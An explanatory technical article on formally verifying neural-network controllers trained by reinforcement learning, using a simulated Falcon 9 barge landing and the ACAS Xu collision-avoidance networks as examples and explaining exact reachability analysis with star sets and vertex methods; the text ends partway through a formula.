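# Formal verification of reinforcement-learning controllers, with a simulated rocket landing as the test case

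## Learned controllers and what it means to prove one safe

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. Computer scientists developed it for software and digital circuits. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes how roboticists adopted it, first for hand-designed controllers and more recently for controllers that are trained neural networks.

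It is hard to show that a network of this kind is safe because nobody wrote its rules. Its behaviour depends on many numerical weights set during training, and an engineer can learn almost nothing by reading them. The remaining options are to test the controller or to prove something about it. Researchers have tried proof on a simulated rocket landing on a barge, in which a small network sets engine power, engine angle and side thrust.

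### How training produces a controller

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step the controller receives the state, a list of numbers that describes the vehicle at that moment (height, speed, tilt and so on), and returns an action, which for a vehicle is another short list of numbers, such as a throttle setting. The simulator then computes the next state and a reward, a single number that scores the step. An episode is one complete run, from a starting state until the vehicle lands, crashes or runs out of time. The rewards of an episode add up to its return,

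R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training looks for the controller with the highest expected return, meaning the highest average over the starting states and over whatever chance the simulator contains.

The rocket-lander controllers were trained with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues introduced in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015). Earlier deep reinforcement learning algorithms, such as the Deep Q Network that played Atari games, estimated the value of each action in a short list and chose the best. A throttle can take any value in a range, so it has no such list. Dividing each control into a few settings would create one, but the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of controls. A robot arm with seven joints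 and three settings per joint has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions.

DDPG gets round the problem by training two networks together. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the return that follows from taking action a in state s. The actor, μ(s), maps a state straight to one action, and the actor is the controller. The training program repeats these steps many thousands of times:

1. The actor computes an action for the current state, and the program adds random noise to it so that the vehicle tries something new. The simulator returns a reward r and a next state s′. The program stores the record (s, a, r, s′) in a large memory, the replay buffer.
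2. The program draws a random batch of stored records and computes a target for each, y = r + γQ′(s′, μ′(s′)). This is the reward actually received plus a discounted estimate of everything that comes after it.
3. It adjusts the critic's weights to shrink the average of (Q(s, a) − y)². Then it adjusts the actor's weights so that Q(s, μ(s)) rises, using the chain rule: how the critic's estimate changes with the action, multiplied by how the action changes with the actor's weights.
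4. Q′ and μ′ are slow-moving copies of the two networks. The program shifts their weights a small fraction τ of the way towards the current ones, θ′ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ′. Without the copies the target would jump with every adjustment of the critic, and Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning then went very poorly in many of their tasks.

Old records stay useful even though a worse version of the actor produced them. According to OpenAI's tutorial *Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, this is because the equation linking an action's value to its reward and the next state's value should hold for every possible transition, however the action was chosen. The algorithm (DDPG) is more than ten years old and still in use. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) proposes a different way to sample the stored records, and *A Unified Dynamics Framework for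 Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) applies DDPG to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows pipelines, with τ = 0.005.

When training ends, the noise goes and the critic has no further use. What remains is the actor, a fixed function from states to actions, and this function is what a verifier examines. In most of the work on verification it is a ReLU network. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a bias vector and replaces every negative result with zero:

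z = max(0, Wx + b)

The replacement step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. For a given input, each unit is either active and passes its value on unchanged, or inactive and outputs zero. Across inputs that produce the same pattern of active and inactive units, the network is a linear function. The network is therefore piecewise linear, and each part of the input space covered by one linear piece is called a linear region.

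### What average reward and sampled tests leave out

*Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) measures a learned controller's performance as its average reward over a number of test episodes. This measure is common, but it is a poor guide to rare events. Suppose a landing scores 100 points, a crash scores −100, and a controller crashes once in 10,000 episodes. Its average is 99.98, against 100 for a controller that never crashes. A test of 1,000 episodes will show no crash about nine times in ten.

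Similarly, a state that seldom appears in the replay buffer during training has little effect on the network's weights, so the actor's output there depends largely on what it learned from other states. Yang and colleagues add that training covers only finitely many states, so maximising long-term reward does not necessarily prevent rare states that lead to unsafe actions.

More tests reduce the space between tested states but can't eliminate it, because a region of continuous states contains infinitely many points. If the state has six components, a grid with 100 values for each has 10¹² points, and a thin linear region with a bad output could still lie between two neighbouring points. Samples can support a proof only when combined with a fact about the points between them, such as a limit on how fast the output can change with the input.

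ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype replaced its lookup table of over 2 GB with 45 ReLU networks, each of which turns five measurements of an encounter into scores for five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to either side). These networks have been one of the most popular benchmarks for neural-network verifiers since Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried their method on them in *Reluplex* (2017).

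Engineers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient to rule out faults. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, later checked how much a test of that size can miss. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations each, for encounters in which the two aircraft also converge vertically. Only seven of the 150 million runs were unsafe, so more than nine batches in ten found none. In all seven, the system's own aircraft was flying at 343 feet per second or slower. By working backwards from collisions instead of sampling, Bak and Tran found a collision in which it was flying at 964 feet per second.

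### Stating a safety property and checking it

A proof needs a precise claim. Yang and colleagues define a safety property as a pair of sets: an input region I and a set U of unsafe outputs. A network N is safe on the property if

N(x) ∉ U for every x ∈ I.

For ACAS Xu, *I* might contain every encounter in which the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, and *U* every output that gives "clear of conflict" the best score. Katz and colleagues proved a property of this kind for 42 of the networks. The proof covers every encounter in the region, including those never simulated.

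The proof covers only the two sets, so somebody has to choose them well. Another property required that clear of conflict never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. That rule was too strict, but a rule can just as easily be so lax that a controller satisfying it may still do something its designers would have forbidden had they thought of it.

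The definition has an equivalent form that most verifiers work with. The reachable set of I is the set of all outputs the network can produce from it,

R(I) = {N(x) : x ∈ I},

and the network is safe exactly when R(I) and U have no point in common. Infinitely many questions about single states thus become one question about whether two sets overlap. Some algorithms compute R(I) itself, which is exact analysis. Others compute a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it, an over-approximation.

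In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) call a verification method sound if a property holds whenever the method reports that it does. They call a method complete if it never answers "unknown" and never reports a violation that doesn't exist. All the methods in their survey are sound, but only some are complete.

A toy controller shows how a method can be sound without being tight. Its single input is the tilt x of a craft, anywhere between −1 and 1. It has two outputs: right thrust, max(0, x), and left thrust, max(0, −x). At least one thruster is always off, so on a plot of right thrust against left thrust, the reachable set is an L made of the two segments from the origin to 1 on each axis. The smallest box around the L is the unit square, which is what a method computes if it tracks only the highest and lowest value of each output.

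If the safety rule forbids thrust above 1.5 on either side, the whole square lies outside the forbidden zone. The L lies inside the square, so the crude method proves the controller safe with very little computation. If the rule instead forbids firing both thrusters above half power at once, the method raises an alarm because the upper right quarter of the square breaks the rule. The alarm is false, since the L comes nowhere near that quarter. Splitting the inputs at x = 0 and drawing a box for each half removes it, because the two boxes shrink to the two strokes of the L. The method cannot make the opposite error of passing an unsafe controller, because if any real output lay in the forbidden zone, any set containing all the real outputs would overlap the zone too.

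Engineers accept false alarms because exact answers can take too long to compute. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which means that in the worst case, every known complete method needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. A complete method is guaranteed to give an answer only if it has enough time, and that may be more time than is available. Their method, Reluplex, never finished on one of ten ACAS Xu properties, and on another it ran out of time for four of the 45 networks.

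The definitions of soundness also assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex in floating-point arithmetic and checked the accumulated error, but they acknowledge that this check does not guarantee soundness.

One can also search for a violation instead of attempting a proof, an approach Manganaris and colleagues discuss as falsification. A single bad input proves the controller unsafe, but failing to find one doesn't prove it safe, however long the search runs.

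### One decision or a whole flight

Everything so far concerns a single evaluation of the network: a state goes in, an action comes out, and a rule forbids some of the actions. This is a single-decision check, also known as an open-loop check. Whether the vehicle stays out of trouble for a whole flight is a different question. The action changes the state, the controller then acts on the new state, and so on:

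sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, N(sₜ))

where f stands for the physics. Closed-loop analysis asks whether any sequence of this kind, from any permitted start, ever enters a dangerous state. It needs a model of the physics, which the single-decision check does without.

ACAS Xu shows why the two questions should be kept separate. Its networks had already been proved to satisfy many single-decision properties when Bak and Tran examined the closed loop. Their assumptions favored the system, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Their search still found near-collisions, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart, and usually found the first within a minute. In one case, the system's own aircraft is slow, and the two nearly collide even though the networks command a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range. In another, the aircraft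 is already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks steer it back in. These results don't contradict the earlier proofs, because a controller can obey a sensible rule at every decision and still act too late or reverse the progress made by its previous turn.

A controller that breaks a single-decision rule at some state in a region is not necessarily unsafe either. It may never reach that state in flight, or it may recover a second later.

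Closed-loop proofs also rely on containing sets. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023) applies the argument to a controller and its physics together: if an overestimate of the reachable states avoids the danger zone, the real states do too. The hard part is keeping the overestimate small. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, points out that the network's outputs affect its next inputs, so slack in the bounds at one step carries into the next and compounds. Liu and colleagues left closed-loop safety out of their survey. According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that push sets of states through controller and physics depend on highly accurate, deterministic models and have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

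Yang and colleagues wrote the rocket lander's safety rules as properties of a single controller decision. Proving one therefore establishes what the controller will output across a region of states, but not where the rocket will go next.

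## The simulated rocket landing and its two safety rules

The rocket lander is a two-dimensional simulation of the landing of a Falcon 9, SpaceX's partly reusable rocket. The rocket's first stage can fly back after launch and land upright, often on a barge at sea. In the simulation, a controller has to bring the stage down onto the centre of the barge without letting it tip over or crash.

### Where the simulator comes from

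Reuben Ferrante wrote the simulator and published the code on GitHub as arex18/rocket-lander. The repository dates from August 2017, according to its ecosyste.ms index entry, *rocket-lander*. The simulator is written in Python and uses the Box2D physics engine to compute motion. *vertical rocket landing simulation and control*, a description of the project, gives the mass and thrust as estimates for Falcon 9, scaled to the size of the simulated world. The simulated rocket therefore behaves plausibly, but a proof about it does not carry over to the real vehicle.

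Ferrante modelled the program on Lunar Lander, an exercise from OpenAI's collection of test problems for reinforcement learning. In the usual version, the controller picks one of four actions at each step: do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire the left or right side engine. According to the current documentation, Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the engines are either on or off because the best landing uses either full throttle or none under Pontryagin's maximum principle, a theorem of optimal control. Lunar Lander also has a continuous version, but Ferrante's rocket has continuous controls from the start, including an engine that swivels.

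Ferrante used the simulation to compare learned controllers with classical ones. The classical methods included PID control, which computes a correction from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, and model-predictive control, which uses a model of the physics to plan a short way ahead. DDPG, a learned controller, did best according to SourcePulse's project summary, *rocket-lander*, but Ferrante describes some of the controller code as messy and untested in his notes.

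Dylan Vogel and Gerasimos Maltezos later adapted the simulator for a 2023 course at ETH Zurich, according to the opening comment in Ferrante, Vogel and Maltezos's *Source code for do_dpc.environments.legacy_coco_rocket.rocketlander*. In *rocket-lander*, a student project on a closely related lander, Laporte found that PID control worked from easy starting positions but failed from harder ones. Such failures are the usual argument for using a learned controller, which may work where a simple formula does not.

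### What the controller receives and commands

An action consists of three numbers:

- F_E, the power of the main engine at the bottom of the rocket, from 0 to 1.
- φ, the angle of that engine relative to the rocket's body, from −15° to 15°.
- F_S, the side thrust, from −1 to 1. Two nitrogen thrusters sit on either side of the rocket near the top, and this one number controls both. At −1 the right thruster runs at full throttle and the left one is off. At 1 it is the other way round.

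The simulator's original state has six components. Yang and colleagues added the three values of the previous action to improve the controller's performance, which makes nine inputs. A prime marks the previous values.

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| x | horizontal position relative to the landing point | unbounded |
| y | height above the landing point | 0 upwards |
| v_x, v_y | horizontal and vertical velocity | unbounded |
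| θ | tilt | −180° to 180° |
| ω | angular velocity, the rate at which the tilt changes | unbounded |
| F_E′ | previous engine power | 0 to 1 |
| φ′ | previous engine angle | −15° to 15° |
| F_S′ | previous side thrust | −1 to 1 |

The barge moves horizontally on the water. The controller has no separate input for this motion, so only x, the distance to the barge, reflects it.

The simulator defines side thrust, F_S, as left minus right, so F_S is positive when the left thruster is stronger. The left thruster expels gas to the left, which pushes the top of the rocket to the right. Yang and colleagues describe their rule for negative tilts as one that stops the rocket from tilting to the right, so a negative tilt is a lean to the right, and a negative ω means that the rocket is rotating further to the right.

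The engine angle is less intuitive because the engine pushes at the bottom. When a broom balanced on someone's hand leans right, they move their hand right, and the rocket's tail has to move the same way. A negative φ counts as a correction under the rule for a rightward lean, so it should push the tail right and bring the nose back left.

In Laporte's version, the engine angle can jump to any new value from one frame to the next, at 60 frames per second, whereas a real engine takes time to swivel. If the controller decides once per frame, it makes 600 decisions in a ten-second descent.

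An episode ends when the rocket strays too far to the side, leaves the permitted range of heights, drops below the barge, or tilts too far for the controller to recover. Yang and colleagues describe the starting state and the reward only as similar to Lunar Lander's. According to a tutorial by the online school Neuromatch, Lunar Lander deducts 100 points for a crash and awards 100 for coming to rest, plus 10 for each leg that touches the ground. It also deducts 0.3 points for every frame in which the main engine fires and 0.03 for a side engine. These rules reward a good landing that uses little fuel, but none of them penalises a single command for pushing in the wrong direction, so a controller can collect a high return and still occasionally issue such commands.

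### The network

Yang and colleagues' controller is a ReLU network with nine inputs, five hidden layers of 20 units each, and three outputs. Its 1,943 weights and biases make it tiny by the standards of current neural networks. It has 100 ReLU units, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network, but it has nine inputs rather than five, so a verifier must cover a region with more dimensions.

The critic has the same five hidden layers and takes 12 inputs, nine for the state and three for the action. Yang and colleagues trained each controller for 1,000 episodes, with a replay buffer of 400,000 records and a learning rate ten times higher for the critic than for the actor. They tested their repair method on three of these controllers, each of which broke at least one of the two safety properties.

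Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) also use this benchmark in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*. They take networks of the same shape and the same two properties, and estimate the probability of a violation.

### The two properties

Each property covers one direction of tilt. Property 1 is for a rocket that leans to the right:

input region I₁: −20° ≤ θ ≤ −6°, ω < 0, φ′ ≤ 0, F_S′ ≤ 0

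unsafe outputs U₁: φ ≥ 0 and F_S ≥ 0

This rule applies when the rocket leans right by 6 to 20 degrees and is still rotating right, and neither of the last two steering commands pushed it right. The controller must then push it back to the left with the engine angle, the side thrusters or both. The unsafe set contains the actions that use neither to push left. One of these is φ = 0, F_S = 0, so leaving both controls in neutral violates the rule.

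Property 2 is the mirror image, for a rocket that leans to the left:

input region I₂: 6° ≤ θ ≤ 20°, ω ≥ 0, φ′ ≥ 0, F_S′ ≥ 0

unsafe outputs U₂: φ ≤ 0 and F_S ≤ 0

The two properties are symmetric except at ω = 0, where property 2 covers a rocket holding a steady lean to the left, but property 1 does not cover one holding a steady lean to the right.

Although the two rules mirror each other, proving that a controller satisfies one doesn't prove that it satisfies the other, because training doesn't produce a symmetric network even when the physics is symmetric. For example, one of Yang and colleagues' three controllers broke property 1 but satisfied property 2.

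Neither rule restricts position, velocity or previous engine power, so the same requirement applies high above the sea and a moment before touchdown. The rules also limit steering, because the rocket steers by leaning. The main engine pushes roughly along the body, so a rocket that has come down too far to the left needs to lean right for a while to reach the barge. The rules allow this, but once the lean passes 6 degrees and is still growing, at least one control has to work against it.

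### Why the last layer can be ignored

The raw outputs of the network, y₁, y₂ and y₃, can be any real numbers, while the controls have limits. The controller fits the one to the other with the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1:

F_E = 0.5 · tanh(y₁) + 0.5

φ = 15° · tanh(y₂)

F_S = tanh(y₃)

This is a problem for a method that works on ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it turns a polytope into a collection of polytopes. The tanh function bends straight lines, so the set of possible commands has curved sides, and an exact method built for polytopes cannot represent it.

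Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by stopping just before the tanh. They can do so because both properties depend only on signs, and tanh preserves them. Its definition shows why:

tanh(y) = (eʸ − e⁻ʸ) / (eʸ + e⁻ʸ)

The denominator is always positive. The numerator is positive when y is positive, zero when y is zero and negative when y is negative. So φ ≥ 0 exactly when y₂ ≥ 0, and F_S ≥ 0 exactly when y₃ ≥ 0. The two unsafe sets become

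U₁: y₂ ≥ 0 and y₃ ≥ 0

U₂: y₂ ≤ 0 and y₃ ≤ 0

with y₁ free to take any value. On a plot of y₃ against y₂, property 1 forbids the upper right quadrant and property 2 the lower left. This step loses nothing. If the raw outputs stay out of the quadrant, the real commands obey the rule, and if one raw output lands in the quadrant, the real command breaks it.

The same method works for limits other than zero, because tanh is increasing and so any limit on a single control becomes a limit on a single raw output. A stricter version of property 1 might require an engine angle of −3° or lower, or a side thrust of −0.2 or lower. Both thresholds are a fifth of the maximum, and tanh(−0.203) is about −0.2, so the rule would become y₂ ≤ −0.203 or y₃ ≤ −0.203. The forbidden set would still be a quadrant, with its corner moved slightly. A rule about the combined effect of the controls would be harder to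 handle, because the engine's turning force depends on both its power and its angle, and the rule's boundary would be a curved surface in the raw outputs.

### What the rules let through

Suppose the rocket leans 10 degrees to the right, is rotating further that way, and meets the other conditions of property 1. Three possible outputs show how the rule works.

If (y₂, y₃) = (−0.3, 0.4), the engine angle is −4.4° and the side thrust is 0.38, so the left thruster fires at 38 per cent. The engine pushes the rocket back upright, while the thruster pushes it further over. The action still passes because one of the two controls has the right sign.

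If (y₂, y₃) = (0.01, 0.02), the engine angle is 0.15° and the side thrust is 0.02. This action fails because both signs are wrong, even though it is almost the same as leaving both controls in neutral for a fraction of a second.

With (y₂, y₃) = (−0.001, 3), the engine angle is −0.015°, which is far too small to matter, and the side thrust is 0.995, so the left thruster pushes the rocket over with almost all its force. This is the worst of the three actions, yet it passes because y₂ is just below zero.

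Property 1 thus checks that at least one correction has the right direction, but not how strong the correction is or whether the other control overwhelms it. A controller may steer badly without ever violating the property, and a violation may be harmless.

The gap is wider still because neither property mentions engine power. Even swivelling the engine a full 15 degrees turns the rocket very little if the engine is barely running. With y₁ = −3, the power is 0.25% of the maximum, so a controller could satisfy property 1 in this state by swivelling an engine that is practically off.

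Property 1 has another gap because it applies only if the previous commands, φ′ and F_S′, are both zero or negative. After the first or the third action above, the previous side thrust is positive, so the next state lies outside the input region even if the rocket is still leaning and rotating to the right. Until both previous commands are zero or negative again, the controller may push the wrong way with both controls without breaking the rule.

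A controller can satisfy both properties without using its inputs. For example, one that always returns (y₁, y₂, y₃) = (−3, −0.1, 0.1) keeps the engine angle at about −1.5°, which satisfies property 1, and the side thrust at about 0.1, which satisfies property 2. A two-line proof shows this for every state. But this controller leaves the engine nearly off, so the rocket falls onto the barge or into the sea.

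No one would deploy such a controller, and its average reward would immediately reveal the problem. But it shows that checking the two properties is no substitute for testing whether the rocket lands. The properties do not cover touchdown speed, distance from the centre of the barge or fuel, and they do not apply at tilts below 6 or above 20 degrees. Yang and colleagues therefore define a repair as successful if the controller satisfies the properties and its average reward falls by no more than a set amount.

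The rules forbid every action in which both steering controls are neutral or push a leaning rocket further over. That includes the most dangerous combination, with both at full strength in the wrong direction. This is a weak requirement, but three controllers trained with a standard algorithm failed to meet it. It is also a useful benchmark for verifiers because the answer is clear-cut. The forbidden set has two flat sides, and the only difficulty is finding out whether the network can reach it.

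### How the input region became finite

Reachability analysis works on bounded sets, but the properties as written leave five of the nine inputs unbounded in at least one direction. They set no limits on x, y or the two velocities, and they limit ω on one side only. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced each infinite bound with the limit of the states that the original controller had visited during training.

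The result is a nine-dimensional box containing every combination of values within the limits, including many that never occurred in training. If one training state had a very high descent speed and another had a very low height, the box includes states with both. The check therefore covers far more than the training data, and a violation counts against the controller even in a state that no flight would reach.

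The verifier checks only states within the limits, and a ReLU network that satisfies a property there can violate it outside them. Suppose that at high sideways speeds v the network follows a single linear piece with y₂ = 0.1v − 0.4, while y₃ stays positive. If training never went beyond v = 3, then y₂ is at most −0.1 on this piece and property 1 holds. At v = 5, y₂ is 0.1 and the same controller violates the property. The verification result is still correct, because this state lies outside the region that was checked.

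This matters less for x and y than for velocity and angular velocity. An episode ends when the rocket leaves the permitted area, so no simulated flight continues far outside it, and cutting off x and y there loses little. The conditions that end an episode include no such limit on velocity or angular velocity. A gust of wind, a faster approach or an engine fault could give the rocket a speed or spin that it never had in training, which is when a guarantee would be especially desirable.

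The limits also depend on the training run. A run with wilder early episodes produces a larger box, and a run that soon settles into smooth descents may produce a smaller one. Two controllers can therefore both satisfy property 1 even though their proofs cover different regions, and the controller with the smaller box has the easier test. Fixed limits, based on what the vehicle might physically encounter, would make the results comparable and closer to what an engineer needs to know.

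## Computing exactly what a ReLU controller can output

To prove one of the rocket lander's properties, a verifier has to show that the network's raw outputs stay out of one quadrant for every state in a nine-dimensional box. An exact reachability algorithm does this by computing the network's outputs for the whole box at once. This is possible because multiplying by weights and adding biases turns a polytope into another polytope, and the ReLU turns a polytope into one or more polytopes. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) states more generally that if the input set is a union of polyhedra (polytopes that may be unbounded), so is the output set of every layer.

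### Pushing a set through the layers

The exact algorithm that Yang and colleagues build on works through the network one layer at a time, and through each layer one neuron at a time:

1. Multiply every point of the set by the layer's weights and add the biases. In the rocket controller's first hidden layer, this turns the nine-dimensional box into a flat nine-dimensional sheet in a 20-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each neuron.
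2. Pick a neuron and find the lowest and highest value of its coordinate anywhere in the set.
3. Apply the ReLU. If the whole range is zero or above, leave the set as it is. If the whole range is below zero, set the coordinate to zero everywhere, which flattens the set. If the range crosses zero, cut the set in two where the coordinate equals zero, keep the positive part and flatten the negative part.
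4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the layer's other neurons, on every piece produced so far. The order of the neurons makes no difference.
5. Go on to the next layer with all the pieces. The output layer has no ReLU, so it needs only step 1.
6. Intersect each final piece with the unsafe set. The network is safe if every intersection is empty.

The last step has to check more than the corners of each piece, because a piece can overlap the forbidden quadrant even when all its corners lie outside. For example, the segment from (y₂, y₃) = (−1, 3) to (3, −1) has both ends outside the quadrant that property 1 forbids, but its midpoint, (1, 1), lies inside. The algorithm therefore has to cut the piece along the sides of the quadrant and check whether any part lies inside.

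### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

y = 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + b, for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1

The output is unsafe if y ≤ 0, and b is a bias to be chosen later.

Before the ReLU, the hidden neurons have the values z₁ = x and z₂ = −x. On a plot of z₂ against z₁, the input interval becomes the segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). The algorithm cuts this segment at (0, 0), where z₁ changes sign. On the part with x ≤ 0, it sets z₁ to zero, so this part becomes the segment from (0, 1) to (0, 0). The part with x ≥ 0 still runs from (0, 0) to (1, −1).

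The other neuron needs no cut. On the part with x ≤ 0, z₂ is between 0 and 1, so nothing changes. On the part with x ≥ 0, z₂ is between −1 and 0, so the algorithm sets it to zero and the part becomes the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The output layer then gives

y = −x + b for −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, which covers the range from b to 1 + b

y = 2x + b for 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, which covers the range from b to 2 + b

Together, the outputs fill the interval [b, 2 + b].

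With b = 0.25, the output range is [0.25, 2.25]. Every output is positive, so the network is safe for every input between −1 and 1.

With b = −0.5, the range is [−0.5, 1.5] and the network is unsafe. For negative x, the output is −x − 0.5, which is unsafe (≤ 0) when x ≥ −0.5. For positive x, the output is 2x − 0.5, which is unsafe when x ≤ 0.25. The unsafe inputs are therefore exactly those in the interval [−0.5, 0.25].

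### Tracing a violation back to its states

The output alone is not enough to identify these inputs. With b = −0.5, x = −1 and x = 0.5 both give the output 0.5. Once the algorithm has set a negative value to zero, the flattened set no longer contains the original value. The algorithm must therefore record which inputs each piece came from.

It can do this because it makes the cuts so that all the inputs behind one final piece produce the same pattern of active and inactive neurons, and therefore lie in one linear region. *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) describes each final set as one path through the network, defined by the sign of every neuron's input. The linear regions are polyhedra that together fill the whole input space (Gaines and Bi, 2026, *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*), so no state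 falls between two pieces.

Combining linear conditions then gives the unsafe states. If the network computes y = Ax + k on a region, the unsafe states in that region are those that satisfy the region's linear conditions and for which Ax + k lies in the unsafe set. These states also form a polytope, and the union of these polytopes over all regions is exactly the set of unsafe states in the input region.

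In *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues constructed the complete set of unsafe inputs for an ACAS Xu network that violated a property. The network's reachable set had 421 pieces, 60 of which overlapped the unsafe set. Once they had computed the reachable set, constructing the set of unsafe inputs took about one second. They point out that random simulation can often find one unsafe input quickly, but finding all of them is much harder.

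For the rocket lander, the result is a list of nine-dimensional polytopes, whose corners Yang and colleagues later use as starting states for retraining. Even an exact list does not directly give the size of the unsafe region. For an aircraft benchmark with five inputs, Yang and colleagues estimate the unsafe share of the input region by sampling, but they omit this for the rocket because sampling works poorly in nine dimensions.

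Vincent and Schwager (2022) enumerate the linear regions in the input space instead of layer by layer, so their algorithm can report an unsafe region without computing the rest. A layer-by-layer algorithm can also report an unsafe region early if it uses depth-first search, which follows one piece to the output before starting the next. Depth-first search also saves memory because it stores fewer unfinished pieces.

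### Two ways to store a polytope

The algorithm maps sets, finds ranges and makes cuts many thousands of times, so its speed depends heavily on how it stores a polytope. The obvious way is as a list of linear constraints, one for each flat side. A cut then only requires adding a constraint, but multiplying the set by a weight matrix is slow because, according to Bak and colleagues, it requires converting from sides to corners and back.

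A star set avoids this conversion. Tran and colleagues define it by a centre c, vectors v₁ to vₘ, and linear constraints on the weights α₁ to αₘ:

Θ = {c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ : Cα ≤ d}

To pass a star set through a layer's weights W and biases b, the algorithm replaces c with Wc + b and each vᵢ with Wvᵢ, and keeps the constraints on α. To cut the set, it translates the condition into one more constraint on α and leaves c and the vectors unchanged.

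Star sets also make it easy to trace a violation back to the inputs that cause it. If the centre starts at zero and the vectors are the unit vectors, the weights α equal the inputs, and this remains true through every layer. In the toy network, the piece with x ≤ 0 ends up with the output −α + b and the constraint −1 ≤ α ≤ 0. With b = −0.5, the unsafe condition y ≤ 0 adds the constraint α ≥ −0.5. Since α equals x, the unsafe inputs in this piece are −0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.

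Finding a neuron's range takes the most computation, because the stored numbers don't give it directly. The algorithm has to use linear programming, which finds the minimum or maximum of a linear function under linear constraints. A neuron can need two linear programs for every piece, one for each end of its range, and the programs grow as the cuts add constraints. Bak and colleagues save some of this work by keeping one sample point for each piece. If the neuron's value at that point is positive, the range reaches above zero, and the algorithm only has to check the lower end. Exact star-set analysis is also part of newer software such as *StarV*, by Tran, Choi and colleagues, which lets the user choose the linear programming solver.

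*Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) presented the facet-vertex incidence matrix, which makes it possible to find a range without linear programs. The method stores the coordinates of a polytope's vertices (corners) and a matrix of zeros and ones, in which a one means that a given facet (flat side) contains a given vertex. A cube's matrix has six rows and eight columns, with four ones in each row.

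Applying a layer's weights to the set changes the coordinates of its vertices but not the matrix. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum and maximum at vertices, so the algorithm finds a neuron's range by comparing that neuron's coordinate across all the vertices.

Cutting takes more computation than it does with star sets. The algorithm has to compute a new vertex wherever the cutting plane crosses an edge, and it uses the matrix to find which pairs of vertices form an edge. In a cube, these are the pairs that share two facets. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020), which presents an earlier approach, identified intersecting polytopes with the neurons' cutting planes as one of the main difficulties.

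To find the inputs that cause a violation, the method pairs each output vertex with the input vertex it came from. With b = −0.5, the toy network's piece for x ≤ 0 maps the input vertices −1 and 0 to the output vertices 0.5 and −0.5. The output reaches zero halfway between these vertices, so one boundary of the unsafe inputs is halfway between −1 and 0, at −0.5. On the piece for x ≥ 0, the output rises from −0.5 to 1.5 and reaches zero a quarter of the way along, so the other boundary is at 0.25.

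The weakness of this method is the number of vertices. A box with d inputs has 2d facets but 2ᵈ vertices. The rocket's nine-dimensional box has 18 facets and 512 vertices, which a computer handles easily, and an ACAS Xu box has 32 vertices. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a box around it has 2⁷⁸⁴ vertices, a number with 237 digits. A star set can represent the same box with 784 vectors and 1,568 constraints.

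Vertices therefore suit controllers that receive only a few measurements. Zago, Camponogara and Antonelo (2023) also tested their exact vertex method on ACAS Xu in *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*. Exact analysis with star sets can at least start on images, but it may not finish. When Tran and colleagues tried it on five image classifiers, four runs exceeded the one-hour limit. The fifth, on a network of 140 neurons, ran out of memory once they allowed slightly larger changes to the image.

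### Why there are usually far fewer pieces than the worst case

Each neuron can at most double the number of pieces, so a network with n neurons produces at most 2ⁿ pieces. For the rocket controller's 100 neurons, this limit is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ pieces, which would take a computer about 40 trillion years to process at a billion pieces per second.

The actual number of pieces is usually far smaller than the limit. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so its limit is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ pieces, but Bak and colleagues counted 338,600 on one of the properties. The toy network has two neurons and four conceivable patterns, but only two of the patterns cover more than a single point, because x and −x have opposite signs except at x = 0.

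One reason is geometric. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a flat boundary, and flat boundaries can divide a space of few dimensions into only so many parts. Three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven parts, not eight. In general, n boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

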